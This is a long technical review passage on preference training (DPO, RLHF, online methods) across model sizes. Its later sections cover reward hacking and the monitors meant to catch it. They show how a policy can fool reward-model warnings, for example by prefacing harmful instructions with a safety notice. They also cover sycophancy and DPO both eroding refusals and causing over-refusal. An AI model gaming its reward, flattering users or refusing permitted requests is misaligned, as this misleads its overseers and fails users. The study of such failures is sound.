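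Cai and colleagues turn this into a bound on how much one source of losers can improve on another. They compare the first training step under the two sources and measure the difference along the direction that most improves performance on the task. Let $a$ be the average size of this difference over all the pairs, and let $c$ be the share of it that points the wrong way. The net effect is then $a(1-2c)$. If the step sizes of the whole training run add up to $\tau$, the final advantage is at least

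$$K\,a\,(1-2c)-E$$

where $K$ is proportional to $\tau$ and the error $E$ grows at most with $\tau^2$. With $a=1$ and $c=0.2$, the net effect is 0.6. A source with $a=2$ and $c=0.4$ changes the step twice as much but has a net effect of only 0.4. The bound guarantees an advantage only when training is short enough for $E$ to stay small, and nobody can observe $a$ and $c$ directly, so the support for the theory comes from experiments.

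In the most direct experiment, each source model wrote eight wrong programs per problem, and the researchers picked losers to which the reference model gave either low or high probability. They matched the two groups for length and fraction of tests passed. With a 1.5B source model, low-probability losers led to a score of 63.14%, compared with 61.88% for high-probability ones. The reference model's probability therefore affects the score even when the source model stays the same.

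Another experiment suggests that the contrast between a right and a wrong answer is only part of the benefit. Cai and colleagues paired each winning answer with a wrong answer to an unrelated problem. Training still worked better than with gibberish as the losing answer, by 1.28 points for the 7B model. Even when they scrambled the order of the code tokens in the losing answers, those answers were more useful than gibberish at every model size.

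We can't tell from these results which way the pairs biased Li's ranking. Cai and colleagues used only DPO, and SimPO may respond differently because it has no reference model. To separate the effects of size and data, a researcher could train the model at each size once on a shared set of pairs and once on pairs that model wrote itself.

### Online training and the source of its reward

The only successful online method in Li's study was SGRPO, a version of GRPO that computes its update token by token. At 0.5B it roughly matched DPO, scoring 32.45% to DPO's 33.97%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. At 1.5B it was clearly better, scoring 58.00%, which was 8.9 points above DPO and the best result at that size. Li did not run SGRPO at 3B or 7B, where it would have required more processors.

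Li suggests that the 1.5B model wrote enough correct solutions to learn from, while the 0.5B model did not. Li's runs sampled four answers per problem, and GRPO learns nothing from the reward if all four get the same mark. If every problem were equally hard and a model solved each with probability $p$, the chance of a useful group would be

$$1-p^4-(1-p)^4$$

Using the untrained models' scores as $p$ gives 58% at 0.5B and 77% at 1.5B. The true shares are lower because problems differ in difficulty, but the calculation supports Li's explanation.

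The choice of online method affected scores even more than the choice between SGRPO and DPO. GSPO, which computes the update for whole answers, scored 12.6 points below SGRPO at 0.5B and 18 points below at 1.5B. The third variant, CISPO, ended near zero at 0.5B and at 5% at 1.5B, apparently because training broke down.

SGRPO's reward probably came from checking the final number. Li doesn't describe the reward in the study, but oxRL's documentation lists a right-or-wrong check for GSM8K and, separately, a trained reward model. If Li used the check, SGRPO's lead over DPO doesn't show that an explicit reward model is better than an implicit one. SGRPO had fresh answers and a nearly error-free reward, and most preference-based training has no such reward.

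Swamy's experiments come closer to that comparison. Online DPO with an explicit reward model beat offline DPO across model sizes, so the ranking didn't reverse. However, the online runs started from a policy already trained with DPO, and the task was summarising Reddit posts, which is very different from solving maths problems.

### Comparisons at a single size

Most comparisons of training methods vary the method but keep the model size fixed. Li cites two 2024 studies that compared DPO with PPO, one by Xu and colleagues and one by Ivison and colleagues. Li also cites a larger 2025 study, in which Spangher and colleagues ranked 17 algorithms using 3,500 runs. According to Li, the 2025 study used only one model size, so it couldn't show whether the ranking reverses at other sizes.

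Li's study also includes a ranking of this kind, comparing DPO with 19 variants at 1.5B, with five seeds each. Li concludes that none is better than DPO. After a correction for making 19 comparisons, only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower. The best variant, ORPO, which combines fine-tuning and preference learning in one loss, averaged 53.9%, against 49.8% for DPO.

Li infers from this that changing the loss function is worth only about 1 point, but the data don't support so strong a claim. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between seeds. If a variant's scores varied as much, it would have needed a lead of about 6 points to be significant with five runs each, so ORPO's 4-point advantage could be real despite falling short of that. Li also reports that 12 of the 20 methods finished with identical training losses across all five seeds, even though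 every method's test scores varied, so it isn't clear what the repeated runs measured.

There is a theoretical reason to expect online methods to beat DPO on some datasets. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference methods, explain it in terms of coverage, meaning how well the training answers represent the answers that a policy might write. If $\mu$ is the distribution of answers in the data, they measure how well it covers a policy $\pi$ by

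$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right]$$

A large value means poor coverage. Suppose answer A makes up 50% of the data, B 49% and C 1%. The value is 2 for a policy that always writes A and 100 for one that always writes C.

According to the theorem that Raheja and Pochhi cite, offline methods such as DPO are guaranteed to find the best policy only if their data cover every possible policy well, whereas online methods need good coverage of only the best policy. If A is the best answer in the example, the data are adequate for an online method, but DPO could drift towards C, about which it has almost no information. An online method would generate C, receive a low reward for it and move away. Raheja and Pochhi argue that this explains why PPO has outperformed DPO when the preference data were not diverse.

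The coverage condition doesn't include parameter count, so with a fixed set of pairs, the theorem gives no reason to expect the ranking to reverse as models grow, unlike theories based on mis-specification, in which a small model can't represent the right policy. But if each model generates its own pairs, coverage can change with size because a larger model produces a different range of answers.

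## Theories of why capacity could reverse the ranking

In theory, DPO and classic RLHF arrive at the same policy if the networks can represent any reward and any distribution over answers, which real networks can't. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) works out which method does better when a network is too limited to meet this condition. The paper uses "RLHF" only for the classic method with an explicit reward model.

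Each network has a class, the set of functions it can represent with some setting of its parameters. A reward class is adequate if it contains the true reward, and a policy class is adequate if it contains the policy that maximises the true reward minus the KL penalty. Otherwise, the class is mis-specified. The theory compares trained policies on this penalised objective. It assumes that labellers' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the compared answers come from the reference model, that the data are unlimited, and that training always finds the best function in the class.

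### The four cases

| | Reward class adequate | Reward class too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class adequate | both methods find the best policy | DPO finds the best policy, and RLHF can do worse |
| Policy class too weak | RLHF finds the best policy in the class, and DPO can do worse | either method can win |

A three-answer example shows how each method can fail. Suppose someone asks for a recipe. Answer A gives every quantity in grams, B gives every quantity in ounces, and C switches between the two. The true reward is 1 for A and B, and 0 for C. The reference model gives each answer a probability of one third, and $\beta=0.1$. The best policy gives A and B almost half its probability each, and scores 0.959 on the penalised objective.

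Now suppose the policy class is too weak. The policy has one adjustable number, which makes it favour grams or ounces, and the logit of C is always halfway between those of A and B. The policy can't make C less likely than both A and B, but it can make C rare by strongly favouring one unit. RLHF learns the true reward and arrives at a policy that writes A more than 99.99% of the time and scores 0.890.

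DPO leaves the same policy unchanged, with a score of 0.667. Labellers choose A over B half the time, which favours equal probabilities for A and B. They prefer A to C and B to C, but moving A above C moves B below C by the same amount, so these preferences cancel out.

If the reward class has this limitation instead, C's score must be the average of the scores of A and B. By the same reasoning, the reward model learns equal scores for all three answers. Reinforcement learning then has no difference in reward to optimize, so the policy stays at 0.667. DPO doesn't need the reward model, and its policy can now be any distribution, so it reaches 0.959.

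When both classes are too weak but can express exactly the same rewards, RLHF and offline DPO give the same policy, as Swamy and colleagues had already shown. Online DPO can then beat both. In one example, the answers have rewards of 24, 12 and 0, and the policy has the same kind of restriction as before. Offline DPO gives the best answer a probability of about 59%. Online DPO raises this to 87%, because the policy generates the best answer more and more often and comparisons involving that answer count for more. However, online DPO can't make up for every weak policy. In a version of the recipe example, the policy still gives each answer a probability of one third, even with a sampling method designed to make online DPO follow the true objective.

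If the two classes differ and both are too weak, a better reward model doesn't guarantee a better policy. In an example from Shi and colleagues, the reward model wrongly scores one of the two good answers below the bad one. RLHF still beats DPO, 0.729 to 0.667, because the faulty reward makes the policy favour the other good answer. They also construct a case in which a larger reward class leads to a worse policy, but the difference in value is only about 0.000005.

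They tested the cases with GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block of layers and its linear head. RLHF beat online DPO when they weakened only the policy, and online DPO won when they weakened the reward model or both. These results match the theory, but the strong reward model was the gold model itself, so RLHF had a perfect reward that developers would not normally have.

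### Which pairs the data compare

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee object in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) that the example of the weak policy depends on a symmetric reward. Without the tie between A and B, the preferences wouldn't cancel as fully. They show that DPO can make the policy worse, even with unlimited, correctly generated labels.

In their analysis, DPO looks for the implicit reward that best reproduces the labellers' choice probabilities. If $n_{ab}$ is the number of comparisons between answers $a$ and $b$, it minimises

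$$\sum_{a,b} n_{ab}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*_{ab}\,\|\,p^\theta_{ab}\big)$$

where $p^*_{ab}$ is the true chance that $a$ beats $b$, and $p^\theta_{ab}$ is the chance that the implicit reward gives. An adequate policy class can match every probability, so the counts don't matter. A weak class has to trade one pair off against another, and the counts decide which pairs it fits.

Suppose answers A, B and C have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and that the policy gives them probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. At the start, $\theta=0$ and the average reward is 2. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO with $\beta=1$ sets $\theta$ to about 1, which correctly puts A one point ahead of C. But this also cuts the probability of B, the best answer, from 33% to 9%, and the average reward falls to 1.85. If the three pairs were equally common, DPO would make B more likely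 instead.

Gopalan and colleagues state that RLHF with the true reward would never lower the average reward. Their fix, AuxDPO, adds adjustable terms to the implicit reward so that the policy no longer has to fit the comparisons by itself. They report that it matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did. This is some evidence that mis-specification matters in practice, though the extra terms may also help for other reasons.

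### Sparse rewards and limited data

With limited data, RLHF can also have an advantage when both classes are adequate. Shi and colleagues show this for two-token answers, where $d$ numbers describe each token and the first token's reward is sparse, meaning that it depends on only $k$ of those numbers. An explicit reward model has to find those $k$ numbers. A DPO policy must also account for which second tokens could follow, much as in Swamy's generation–verification explanation. In this construction, the value of what follows depends on many more of the $d$ numbers, so the policy has a more complicated function to learn.

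The theorem measures the average squared error in the reward gap between winner and loser over $n$ training pairs. The table gives the orders of magnitude with $d=4{,}096$ and $k=50$, ignoring constants:

| Method | Error bound | 60,000 pairs | 17 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $d/n$ | 0.068 | 0.00024 |
| Explicit reward, at most $k$ nonzero weights | $k\log d/n$ | 0.007 | 0.000025 |
| Explicit reward, penalty on the size of the weights | $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ | 0.083 | 0.0050 |

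The tenfold advantage at 60,000 pairs is uncertain because all the figures in that column are upper bounds, and DPO's actual error could be lower than 0.068. The theorem's lower bound of order $d/n$ on DPO's error is proved only for $n$ at least of order $d^2$, which is about 17 million pairs here, before a further logarithmic factor.

The method with the smallest error is also impractical, because it generally has to search through possible sets of $k$ features. The penalty method is efficient, but its bound is no better than DPO's at 60,000 pairs and about 20 times worse at 17 million pairs. Ordinary reward-model training uses neither method. Without a way to exploit sparsity, the general bound for an explicit reward model in this setting is also of order $d/n$.

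The proof also assumes that both tokens in every training answer are the same, that the correct weights for the second token are known in advance, and that the features have a structure chosen to make the policy's target complicated. The theorem doesn't extend directly to answers of three or more tokens. Real rewards may also be less sparse than in the example. Shi's team cite measurements by Yao and colleagues in which a reward model used 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. With $d=4{,}096$, that would make $k$ between 172 and 307, and the bound at 60,000 pairs would rise from 0.007 to between 0.024 and 0.043.

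In experiments with GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, explicit reward models learned more accurately than DPO when data were scarce. This fits the theory but doesn't show that sparsity is the cause. Razin's account, in which implicit rewards depend too much on particular tokens, would also predict this result.

### A claim about large reward models and noisy labels

Guo (2026) claims in a doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*, that when labels don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, RLHF with a sufficiently large reward model can lose less than DPO. The thesis measures the mismatch by $\gamma$, the largest difference between the true choice probabilities and those that Bradley–Terry gives for the best-fitting reward. (This $\gamma$ is unrelated to SimPO's target margin.) The claimed loss is at least of order $\gamma$ for DPO and at most of order $\gamma^2$ for RLHF. If $\gamma=0.1$,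 those orders are 0.1 and 0.01.

The RLHF result assumes that the reward class contains a function within order $\gamma^2$ of the true reward. According to Guo, a neural network meets this condition if its width is at least proportional to the number of items compared divided by $\gamma$.

The proof sketch doesn't explain why training would find that function. For DPO, it assumes that the labels have the probabilities

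$$(1-\gamma)\,\sigma(\Delta r)+\frac{\gamma}{2}$$

where $\Delta r$ is the true reward gap. With a gap of 2 and $\gamma=0.1$, the better answer wins 84.3% of the time instead of 88.1%. The Bradley–Terry loss is then lowest at a gap of about 1.68, and this is equally true for explicit and implicit rewards. A larger reward model may be able to represent the correct gap of 2, but the noisy labels give it no reason to choose that gap over 1.68. The thesis's appendix proves four other theorems from the same chapter but not this one.

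Guo also ran a simulation with 500 items and 50 trials per setting. The scores are expected rewards:

| $\gamma$ | DPO, width 4,096 | RLHF, width 256 | RLHF, width 1,024 | RLHF, width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.944 | 0.938 | 0.940 | 0.942 |
| 0.1 | 0.824 | 0.831 | 0.872 | 0.886 |
| 0.2 | 0.734 | 0.749 | 0.821 | 0.841 |

RLHF was more robust with wider reward models, while width made almost no difference to DPO. But the simulation doesn't support the claimed difference in rates. At width 4,096, doubling $\gamma$ raised RLHF's loss from 0.056 to 0.101, but a quadratic loss would have quadrupled. DPO's loss grew by a similar factor, from 0.120 to 0.210. The benefit of width is worth testing on language models, but one thesis with an incomplete proof is weak evidence that width would reverse a ranking.

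### Predictions for three designs

The four cases lead to different predictions depending on which network a researcher enlarges.

| What grows | Predicted change |
|---|---|
| Reward model only | DPO stays the same. RLHF can move from behind to ahead, then stops improving once the reward class is adequate. |
| Policy only | If the reward model is adequate, RLHF's lead shrinks to zero. If it is too weak, DPO can overtake RLHF. |
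| Both together | RLHF leads if the reward class becomes adequate first. The methods tie once both classes are adequate. |

For the third design, Shi and colleagues expect the reward class to become adequate at a smaller size than the policy class, because a policy has to learn the value of possible continuations as well as the reward. They suggest that this is why developers can often use a small reward model but not a small policy. If the reward and policy classes can express the same rewards at every size, RLHF and offline DPO should perform equally well.

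With limited data, however, doubling $d$ from 2,048 to 4,096 doubles DPO's bound from 0.034 to 0.068 if $k$ stays at 50 and the number of pairs at 60,000. The best bound for an explicit reward rises only from 0.0064 to 0.0069. A larger network could therefore reduce DPO's disadvantage by representing a better policy, or increase it by needing more data. A larger pretrained network may also have more useful features, which the formula doesn't account for when $k$ is fixed.

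### The competence hypothesis

Capacity theories concern whether a policy could represent good answers, but online training can reinforce only the answers that the policy writes. This suggests a competence hypothesis, in which online training helps only once the policy writes enough good answers to learn from. If each answer is independently good with probability $p$, a group of eight contains at least one good answer with probability $1-(1-p)^8$. This probability is less than 1% when $p$ is 0.1%, and 57% when $p$ is 10%.

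Offline DPO can avoid this problem because people or a stronger model can write the preferred answers. Offline training could therefore work better for small policies and online training for large ones, even if the policy class were adequate at both sizes.

The threshold would depend on the task and the reward as well as on model size. A graded reward can score the better of two poor answers higher, so a weak policy may still improve gradually, whereas a right-or-wrong check scores all wrong answers the same. The check also stops helping once every answer is correct, so the benefit of online training should eventually shrink as policies improve.

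Li gave this kind of explanation for why the best online method beat DPO at 1.5B parameters but not at 0.5B, though results at only two sizes can't establish a threshold. In Swamy's experiments, online DPO beat offline DPO at every size, perhaps because even a 1.4B model can write passable summaries of Reddit posts.

### Existing evidence and parameter count

Few experiments test the predictions directly, because researchers rarely compare DPO with RLHF while varying the size of only one network. Shi and colleagues cite Ivison's experiments, where PPO with a good reward model beat DPO, and Rafailov's original experiments, where DPO beat PPO with a weak reward model. The theory predicts this pattern as the reward model grows, but the two studies used different models, data and tasks.

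Hou et al. found that larger policies gained less from training with a fixed 32B reward model, which is relevant to the second design. But they didn't train the larger policies with DPO, so we can't tell whether DPO would have overtaken RLHF.

The evidence is mixed for models that grow together. Lin found a narrower gap for the larger of two Gemma models, which fits the prediction that the methods converge, while Razin found no reversal. But both teams mainly measured how accurately the models ranked answers, and the theory concerns the value of the final policy. The theory doesn't cover Li's reversal between SimPO and DPO, because neither method has a separate reward model.

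Parameter count is a poor measure of whether a model class is adequate. In the GPT-2 experiments, freezing layers changed which method won, although the networks kept the same number of parameters. A class that is adequate for short summaries may be too weak for difficult mathematics. Adequacy also depends on the KL coefficient $\beta$. If a policy can shift the log-odds between two answers by at most 4, it can express an implicit reward gap of up to 4 when $\beta=1$, but only up to 0.4 when $\beta=0.1$.

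A poor result from a small model also doesn't prove that its model class was too weak. Even Razin's 1B implicit reward models had enough capacity to correctly rank nearly all their training pairs, so their errors on paraphrases probably came from how they generalised.

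## Reward-model size and warning signs during training

Developers can't read every answer a policy produces during training, so they watch a few numbers that should show when the policy is getting worse or less safe. The available numbers depend on the training method.

| Method | Signal | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | Scores on fixed harmful and harmless prompts | Answers score worse than a refusal on harmful prompts, or refusals win on harmless ones |
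| Explicit reward model | Disagreement among several reward models | Their scores for the policy's answers spread apart |
| Explicit reward model | Gap to a stronger judge kept out of training | The learned reward rises while the judge's score falls |
| DPO | Reward margin | The margin stops growing or shrinks on held-out pairs |
| DPO | Log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers | The preferred answer becomes less likely |
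| DPO | KL divergence | The policy moves unusually far from the reference model |

Computing the DPO loss already produces the margin and the log-probabilities, but measuring KL divergence requires sampling new answers from the policy. A developer who uses DPO can also score new answers with a separate reward model or judge, but this requires running the extra model that DPO avoids.

### Scores on fixed prompts

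To judge from reward scores whether an answer is safe, a developer needs to compare its score with that of a fixed answer to the same prompt. A single score isn't enough, because adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss. Suppose a prompt asks how to pick a neighbour's lock, and a standard refusal scores 3.0. If the policy's answer scores 2.1, the reward model rates it below refusing, which is a warning. But if the policy learns to put a safety notice before the instructions, and the result scores 3.4, the warning disappears although the answer is still harmful.

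The reward model's labels limit this signal. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset records which of two answers a worker found more harmful. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) checked about 4,200 of the answers that workers had judged less harmful. They classed 43.7% as harmful and 11.8% as acceptable. The other 44.5% were harmless because the model that wrote them had failed, for instance by writing nonsense or repeating the question. A reward model could therefore agree with the workers on every one of these pairs and still give the higher score to a harmful answer in more than 40% of them.

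The audit also found that words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness prompts than in the helpfulness prompts. Models trained on the dataset could become more likely to refuse innocent questions about some groups than about others. The fixed harmless prompts should therefore include questions that mention these groups.

This signal would probably catch disguised harmful answers better with a larger reward model, since size helped so much on WorldPM's adversarial pairs. However, the model can't learn where harm begins from labels that only record which of two answers is worse.

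### Flattery

A larger reward model could have a stronger preference for flattering answers. If labellers tend to prefer answers that agree with them, a reward model can predict their choices better by inferring the user's beliefs and scoring answers higher when they match, and a larger model is likely to be better at this. By contrast, predicting votes more accurately reduced length bias in the WorldPM models, because they had initially relied on length more than the voters did.

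*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., Anthropic, 2022) reported that larger language models, up to 52B parameters, more often repeated a user's stated views. They did so even before preference training, and the explicit reward models rewarded it.

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update did well in standard evaluations and a trial with users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's deployment evaluations did not test for flattery.

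OpenAI's account doesn't give results by reward-model size. Alibaba's and Nvidia's 2025 papers compare reward models of up to 72 billion parameters, but they don't test whether a larger one gives better warning of unsafe or flattering behaviour during training. To test for flattery, a developer could use prompts in which the user states a false belief, and compare the reward model's scores for an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. Repeating the test with reward models of several sizes would show whether size helps.

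### Disagreement among reward models

Reward models trained on the same comparisons should agree on familiar answers and may disagree on unfamiliar ones. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested this idea with groups of five reward models. The models in each group started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random starting values of the score head and the order of the training data.

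The policy can maximise the mean of the five scores, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement:

$$\bar r(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big(r_i(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2$$

Here $\bar r$ is the mean score and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. These invented scores show how the three rewards differ when $\lambda=0.5$:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
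|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Fools one reward model | 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 4.0 | 1.20 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| Fools all five | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

The mean ranks the second answer above the ordinary one, while the other two rewards rank it below. None of the three rewards filters out the third answer, because the reward models all give it the same wrong score.

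With reward models of 44M parameters, using an ensemble in best-of-n sampling raised the final gold reward by about 30% over the average single reward model, and by about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With PPO and noisy labels, a KL coefficient of 0.01 was enough to prevent overoptimisation if the policy maximised the ensemble's lowest score or its penalised mean. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which also reduced performance. Ensembles helped at 7M, 44M and 1.3B parameters, and their gains added to those from using larger reward models.

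Disagreement among the reward models also worked as a warning sign. When the policy maximised only the mean score of the 44M models, the variance among their scores almost tripled during PPO training. With noisy labels, the variance started much higher and grew by a factor of about 2.5. A fixed alarm level would therefore not suit both cases, and a developer would do better to track the change in variance from the start of training.

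These measurements cover only the 44M models, so they don't show whether larger reward models give a more reliable warning. Larger models may make fewer mistakes, but if all five start from the same pretrained model, they can still share mistakes inherited from it.

Running five large reward models also takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead put three score heads on one 1.3B model. This reached a gold reward similar to that of three separate reward models, as measured by a 6.7B gold model. The design makes ensembles of much larger models practical, but the heads share almost all their parameters, so they may be even more likely than separate models to make the same mistakes.

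### Signals that are also part of the reward

In the 44M experiment with noisy labels, the variance rose by only about 20% when the policy was penalised for disagreement among the reward models. The policy may have kept to answers that the reward models judged accurately, or it may have found answers on which they made the same mistake. The variance can't distinguish between these possibilities, but the gold reward showed that the penalty had helped.

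Optimisation can stop a warning sign from detecting bad answers. Suppose 10% of a policy's answers are bad, and disagreement flags 80% of the bad answers and 10% of the good ones. Unflagged bad answers then make up 2% of the total and unflagged good answers 81%, so an unflagged answer has a 2.4% chance of being bad. The developer then penalises flagged answers until the policy stops writing them. If the remaining bad answers earn high rewards, and training raises their odds against the good ones tenfold, about 20% of all answers will be bad and none will be flagged.

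A stronger judge is useful as a warning only if it isn't used in training, including to choose checkpoints. A larger reward model usually narrows the gap between the learned reward and the judge's score, but a narrow gap is less reassuring if the reward model and the judge come from the same family, because they may share mistakes.

### Likelihood displacement in DPO

DPO training directly increases the margin on the training pairs, so a growing margin is weak evidence that the policy is improving. Suppose a harmful prompt has three possible answers, and the training data prefer refusal A to refusal B:

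| | Refusal A (preferred) | Refusal B (rejected) | Harmful answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| After training | 6% | 0.3% | 93.7% |

A's probability has fallen to a tenth of what it was, and B's to a hundredth. With $\beta=0.1$, the margin has risen from zero to $0.1\times\log 10\approx 0.23$, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.58. The implicit reward ranks the two refusals correctly, but the policy now refuses 6.3% of the time, down from 90%.

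In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the log-probability of preferred answers. They first studied it by training models on one prompt at a time with one-word answers. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. This was harmless because the probability moved to variants such as "yes". But when OLMo 1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became much more likely.

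In one experiment, researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO) to try to make two moderately safe models refuse unsafe prompts more often. The instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B each wrote two answers to unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark. A judge model preferred refusals to other answers, and a reward model broke ties. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar falls on test prompts.

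The log-probability of the preferred answers fell too, but this was an ambiguous warning:

| Training | Change in preferred log-probability, Gemma 2B | Llama 3 8B | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose |
| DPO with an added fine-tuning term | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| DPO on answers labelled by people | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |

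Filtering raised refusals more than the fine-tuning term did, even though the preferred answers still became less likely. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, report another case in which this drop in likelihood didn't indicate fewer refusals. They trained models from eight families, mostly of 7B to 12B parameters, on a safety dataset. DPO was among the best methods at preventing harmful answers but made the models refuse too many harmless requests. They show for Gemma 2 that the preferred answers again became less likely.

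The margin can also grow with no visible effect on the policy. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) tried DPO three times on successive versions of a 1.7B Portuguese model, and none of the attempts stopped it from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the margin reached 1.0, which they describe as perfect, but the answers the model generated didn't change. Fine-tuning on examples of safe answers worked better.

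### Which pairs cause displacement

Razin and colleagues trace displacement to pairs whose preferred and rejected answers have similar hidden states. Let $s_w$ be the sum of the hidden states before each token of the preferred answer, and $s_l$ the same sum for the rejected answer. Their measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle s_w,s_l\rangle-\|s_w\|^2$$

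If $s_w=(2,0)$ and $s_l=(3,1)$, the score is $6-4=2$. If $s_l=(0,2)$ instead, it is $0-4=-4$. When the score is high, lowering the rejected answer's probability tends to lower the preferred answer's probability too.

To test this, they divided UltraFeedback comparisons by score and trained on five groups of 512 pairs. The higher a group's scores, the more the preferred answers' log-probability fell. This held for models of 1B, 2B and 8B parameters. The amount of text two answers shared was a poor predictor of this drop. The filtered training in the table used the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores.

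Developers can use CHES scores to spot problems before any damage occurs, because computing the scores takes one pass through the data and no training. The scores depend on the model's hidden states, so developers have to recompute them when they move to a larger model. The experiments show that the scores work at several model sizes but do not show that they work better in larger models.

Some fall in the preferred answers' log-probability is normal. Suppose the reference model has learned to imitate the preferred answers so well that they are typical of what it writes. The average change in their log-probability is then

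$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)\le 0$$

Any change to the policy's distribution must therefore make them less likely on average. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reviews this argument, along with a "squeezing effect", in which DPO moves probability from most answers to the one the model already favours. When the preferred answers come from another source, their probability can rise, as it did with human-labelled answers.

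### KL divergence as a warning

KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, but not whether the change is good. In the example with two refusals and a harmful answer, the divergence is about 1.9. It would be the same if the policy began always writing a single excellent answer that it had previously written 14% of the time.

Setting the coefficient $\beta$ in DPO isn't a substitute for measuring the model's divergence from the reference model. When Cherednichenko and Klypa varied $\beta$ for a Llama 3.1 model, it didn't predictably limit the divergence. At $\beta=0.01$, answer quality collapsed so badly that the rate of harmful answers was no longer informative, because nonsensical answers don't contain usable instructions. Developers therefore need to track the quality of ordinary answers alongside safety.

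There is little evidence that DPO's signals become more reliable with size. In Rafailov's experiments, larger models drifted less with the same KL coefficients, but the accuracy of the implicit reward still didn't predict which policies of a given size were better. In the refusal experiment, the 8B model's refusal rate fell by 41 points and the 2B model's by 26, so being larger didn't prevent the drop. The models come from different families, so they don't establish a trend.

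### DPO and PPO on safety data

An early comparison shows how much DPO's safety depends on its data. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. They scored the answers with evaluation models that had no part in training, and measured helpfulness relative to an already published model.

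| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from that model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further fine-tuning on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Iterative DPO, first round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

Xu's team suspected that the first DPO run did badly because the starting model's answers were unlike those in the preference data. Fine-tuning on safe answers from the dataset reduced this difference and raised the safety rate by 16.4 points. Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised the safety rate to 80.8%. Also removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8% but made the model less helpful. Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety but was still far less helpful, a gap that the safety rate alone would not have shown.

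Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for DPO's dependence on its data. They prove that, with exact optimisation, every policy PPO can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but some policies that minimise the DPO loss cannot be reached by PPO. DPO can favour an answer that is missing from the comparisons and that the reference model never writes, whereas PPO's KL penalty prevents this.

These safety runs used only 7B policies and one reward-model size, so they can't show whether a larger reward model would have made training safer. The more recent *Suan* results suggest that offline DPO with suitable data can prevent most harmful answers, but that over-refusal remains a problem.

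### Should the reward model grow with the policy?

The argument for enlarging the reward model along with the policy is that a stronger policy writes answers that are harder to judge. It can make subtler mistakes and may find more ways to exploit a flawed reward. A reward model that was adequate for a small policy could miss the errors of a large one, and the problem would not be visible in its scores.

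Some evidence supports this. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* cites 2022 work by Alexander Pan and colleagues, who found reinforcement-learning environments in which only the more capable policies exploited a flawed reward. Pan's team did not study language-model training, but in Wang's later experiments with judges of grade-school mathematics, larger judges were harder to fool.

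Results on programming problems fit the argument too. Xu and colleagues trained Code Llama policies of three sizes with test results as a nearly perfect reward. The table gives the share of introductory problems for which at least one of five programs was correct:

| Policy | Fine-tuned | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
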